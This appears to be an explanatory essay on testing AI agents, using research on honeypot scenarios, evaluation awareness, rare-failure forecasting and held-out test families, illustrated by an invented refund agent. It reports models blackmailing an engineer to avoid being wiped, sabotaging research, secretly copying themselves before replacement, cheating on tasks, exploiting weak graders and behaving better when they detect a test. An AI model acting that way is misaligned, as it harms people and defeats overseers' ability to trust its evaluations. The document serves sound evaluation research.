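The test consisted of honeypots, fictional scenarios that give an agent a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. The agent fails if it blackmails him. Other honeypots offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Its initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training data couldn't have included descriptions of the test.

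In their first attempt, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained the model on those. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation than to ignore the temptation.

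In each conversation in another dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. The dataset contained no honeypots, and the assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
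| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows have similarly good scores, but they differed on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result, ahead of the models trained on the small and large honeypot datasets. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like those in the test lowered the test's failure rate without reducing misbehaviour on the separate audit.

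A model with a 1% failure rate on the honeypots may therefore have learned only to resist a familiar kind of temptation, or it may have a more general tendency to act well for similar reasons in situations that look different. Only the audit distinguished between these two cases. Training on near-copies of the honeypots also spoils the original test, because a low failure rate no longer shows whether the wider fault is still there.

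Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The experiment doesn't prove that the advice's difference from the test made it work. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The honeypot data came from a different process, so the two datasets differ in the quality of their answers as well as in their subject.

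Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, also found that selecting good examples is a poor way to remove bad behaviour. In experiments at Google DeepMind, dropping certain prompts from a model's training data did not stop it from blackmailing, but having a different model write the training answers to the same prompts did.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

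But training against a test can also bring improvements that carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits with Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Having to satisfy several benchmarks may have ruled out fixes that suited only one. These results are for the strongest methods from the search, so an average method may carry over less well.

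The shop's developers can make the same mistake without training a model. If they respond to the failed kettle case by adding "refund delivery for cracked kettles" to the agent's instructions, the case will pass, but the instruction is as narrow as the over-specific lessons some agents store.

### From a pass to good behaviour in use

When the refund agent passes all 50 of its scenarios, the developers would like to conclude that it will treat real customers correctly. That conclusion needs three assumptions:

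- The scenarios represent what customers will ask.
- The agent behaves in tests as it does in use.
- Failures are common enough to appear in the number of runs the developers can afford.

If any one of them is false, a perfect score can hide a serious fault.

### Scenarios chosen for other reasons

Developers usually take scenarios from complaints, build them from a grid or write them to explore something they fear, and seldom draw them at random from real use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to provide something "visceral enough to land with people" to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). A test can serve that purpose well, but its 22% result isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

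Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in none of the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result can't rule out harmful actions in situations their current tests don't cover.

An agent's name should be irrelevant to how it behaves, but it can matter. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. The researchers suspect that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that another name weakens its link to the character Anthropic trained. A shop that calls its agent Robin should therefore test it under that name. A CheckList-style invariance test could check for this effect by changing only the agent's name.

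The gap is wider when a test asks a model what it would do instead of letting it act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that is about to be replaced. The questionnaire explains the situation in a few paragraphs, points out that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. A real agent would see a stream of lunch plans, office jokes, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement, and it wouldn't be given a yes-or-no choice.

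Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inferring an agent's safety from such answers takes two steps. The answers must carry over from the bare model to the same model inside a harness, and the behaviour must carry over from one situation to others. They describe their evidence against the first step as preliminary. An evalset that runs the complete agent with its real tools largely avoids the first step but still depends on the second.

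Developers can check how well their scenarios represent real use by grading a random sample of actual conversations against the same criteria. Outsiders may also help. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot at OpenAI (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

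### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the 50 scenarios really are a random sample of customers' requests, and the agent passes each of them once. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 50 passes in 50 independent runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

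The agent could therefore fail about one customer in 17 and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer as the exact calculation.

| Runs, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The table doesn't apply to most evalsets. If the developers run ten scenarios five times each, they have 50 runs but only ten situations, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would handle an eleventh. If they have 50 different scenarios but edited the agent's instructions until all of them passed, those scenarios are no longer a random sample for that agent, and the developers need new ones to calculate the limit.

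A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs on average has only a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A shop that handles 100,000 requests a year should expect about ten such failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing one in testing, its developers would need about 30,000 runs. Those runs would cost about $900 at the 3 cents per trial that Bhardwaj paid for short tests, or at least $150,000 at $5–15 per complex run.

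In 2025, Anthropic published a method for forecasting rare behaviours from a smaller sample. It estimates the chance that each prompt will produce a failure, even if that chance is tiny, whereas an ordinary test records only whether a failure occurred. Developers can estimate this chance by running the prompt many times or, for a fixed piece of text, by using the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. They then look at how quickly the chance rises among the worst prompts and extend the trend.

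The method converts each chance p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the worst prompts, this score rises by about the same amount each time the prompts become ten times rarer. In the invented example below, the developers measure 1,000 prompts and find that the score rises by 0.5 each time. The last three rows continue the pattern.

| How rare the prompt is | Score | Chance of failure in one run |
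|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| Worst 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

If the developers ran each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would most likely see no failures. Yet the forecast implies that a million requests would produce dozens of failures, and that some customers will write a message that makes the agent fail more than a third of the time. Anthropic's researchers found that such forecasts could predict behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled.

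The forecast still requires prompts like those in real use, so it can't make up for an unrepresentative evalset. It is also harder to apply to agents than to single answers, because a failure may depend on dozens of choices and developers would have to rerun the whole task to estimate how likely it is. Monitoring real use is another way to find rare failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed evals and adversarial audits.

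### Agents that recognise a test

Larger samples don't help if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, has become more common in recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For each audit transcript, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice.

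| Model | Audit transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's criticism is that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% could include many choices that made the model look safer than it is, or choices that made no difference to safety. A reader can't correct the audit's other results without knowing which.

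peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. The experiment used a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
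|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The size of the drop may therefore not hold for other tasks. But another of peralice's results also suggests that obvious traps flatter the model. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, it exploited the weakness, and peralice's impression is that it does so about as often as Opus 5.5.

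Awareness of being evaluated can also make an agent look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models performed in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. In each situation, the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

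Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's true objective shifted the success rate substantially in one direction, and telling them a false objective shifted it substantially in the other. Similarly, a refund agent that takes a blocked payment as a test of its resourcefulness may look for a way around the block, whereas with a real customer it would have asked a supervisor.

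These results are more compatible than they first appear, because peralice's extra line said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which hinted at the objective as well as revealing the test. Developers should vary the two separately. The shop could run the same scenarios with no extra line, with a line saying only that this is a test, and with lines naming different objectives, such as following the policy or pleasing the customer. If the refunds differ between these versions, the developers can't assume that the ordinary test result carries over to customers.

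Searching transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will miss some cases where a model is aware of being tested. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect the model's internal activity, but most agent developers can't access that activity and have to rely on comparing behaviour.

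### Goals reconsidered when a long task goes badly

Tests may miss some behaviour because they end too soon. Lucassen argues that an agent good at dropping failed tactics may also drop its developers' aims. Humans seemed to be a counterexample, since they seldom question their larger plans.

A reader of the argument replied that people usually step back after something has failed. Small tactics fail all the time, but most life plans are easy enough that they rarely fail, so people have little reason to reconsider them. Developers want agents to do difficult work in which whole approaches will fail repeatedly, and each failure will give the agent reason to reconsider a higher-level plan or goal. Lucassen started to answer that people don't reconsider their highest aims, then remembered that failures in research had led to doubts about whether to do that research at all. Lucassen accepted that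 the comparison with humans was less reassuring than it had seemed.

If that is right, a short test with a solvable task would show nothing. The refund agent settles most complaints in a few steps and never has a reason to question its instructions. An agent could have such a reason after spending three days on a year of disputed payments and finding that every permitted approach fails.

The same reader objected to Lucassen's suggestion that an agent's values would change as it tried to resolve conflicts between them, much as moral philosophers do. The reader thought this wrongly assumed that an AI would reason like a person, and that the agent was more likely to misapply a goal in a situation its training hadn't covered. Testing Lucassen's idea requires scenarios in which two instructions conflict, while testing the reader's requires unfamiliar situations in which the instructions are clear.

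As a remedy, Lucassen proposed training agents to notice recent mistakes quickly but not to question decisions made long before. The reader objected that an agent that can't notice old mistakes would be poor at hard problems. Lucassen had already conceded that such an agent might sometimes get stuck and need a restart.

Developers can test the idea without settling the dispute. Lucassen proposed copying an agent partway through a long task. One copy continues, while the other replans from a higher level using everything it now knows. If the second copy chooses a better approach, the agent was too slow to reconsider its plan.

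To test the agent's aims, the shop could extend the blocked-refund scenario, in which the agent must not edit the customer's balance instead, to 200 complaints in a sealed environment. The developers could start the failures after 0, 50 or 150 successful refunds and vary how many occur before the run ends. They could then see whether the agent becomes more likely to break the rule as failures repeat or just as the task gets longer.

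*Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests training models on such decisions, including arguments that their real goal differs from the one in their instructions. It warns that this could backfire if the rest of the training pushes the other way. In an extreme example, developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly, then train it as a last step to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. A strong reasoner might decide that this conclusion was a mistake. Developers who try this training would also need to test on arguments that weren't used in it, or they would repeat the problem with the honeypots.

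### Whole families of held-out scenarios

Developers can get better evidence of how an agent will handle unfamiliar situations by holding back some scenarios while they improve it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much those scenarios differ from the ones they used. *Broadening the training set for alignment* explains the degrees of difference using the example of a program that learns to recognise forks with three to five tines. The refund cases in the table are invented equivalents.

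| New fork | New refund case |
|---|---|
| A familiar fork from a new angle | The cracked kettle, with a different customer's name |
| Four tines, when training had only three and five | A complaint after 8 days, when the known cases have 2 and 13 |
| Six tines | A complaint after 200 days, when the known cases stop at 60 |
| A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below | A parcel that a neighbour accepted and then lost |

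If the shop's developers hold out ten of their 50 cases at random, most will be like the first two rows. A held-out case about a cracked vase closely resembles the remaining cases about kettles and mugs, so an agent with a narrow rule about breakages will pass it. Holding out every case in a family, such as all those about lost parcels, leaves no such similar cases in the remaining set.

A workable procedure has five steps:

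1. Group the scenarios by the rule or skill they require, whatever their wording.
2. Lock some groups away from the people and models that edit the agent.
3. Improve the agent with the remaining groups.
4. Before a release, run the locked groups on the old and new versions.
5. If a failure in a locked group leads to a change in the agent, move that group to the regression suite and write a new one to replace it.

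In the invented results below, the developers compare two ways of fixing the refund agent. One adds a separate instruction for each failed case, and the other explains when the shop is responsible for a customer's costs.

| Version | Visible families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60 of 80 (75%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| An instruction for each failed case | 78 of 80 (98%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
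| An explanation of the policy | 76 of 80 (95%) | 37 of 40 (93%) |

Judging by the visible families alone, the developers would probably choose the separate instructions. Results on the held-out families show that those instructions hardly helped in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues used their tests the same way. They valued the honeypots as a measure of progress because most of Anthropic's training was unlike them, an advantage that was lost whenever the researchers trained on near-copies of the honeypots.

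The number of families matters more than the number of cases. If the 40 held-out cases come from two families, they are evidence about only two kinds of unfamiliar situation, however often the agent runs them. Ten families of four cases would show more about how the agent handles a new kind of request. But the developers would still have imagined every case, so a random sample of real conversations is needed to estimate how often the agent fails in use.

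A regression suite supports a narrower claim. The shop can report that this version of the agent, with this model and harness, passed all 50 stored cases in each of three trials, and that faults fixed earlier have not returned in those cases. These runs aren't enough to show that the agent handles refunds correctly. The shop should report the result on held-out families separately, next to the regression score.

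Developers should also revise their claims when evidence from outside the evalset contradicts them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed what its models had done during cybersecurity evaluations.
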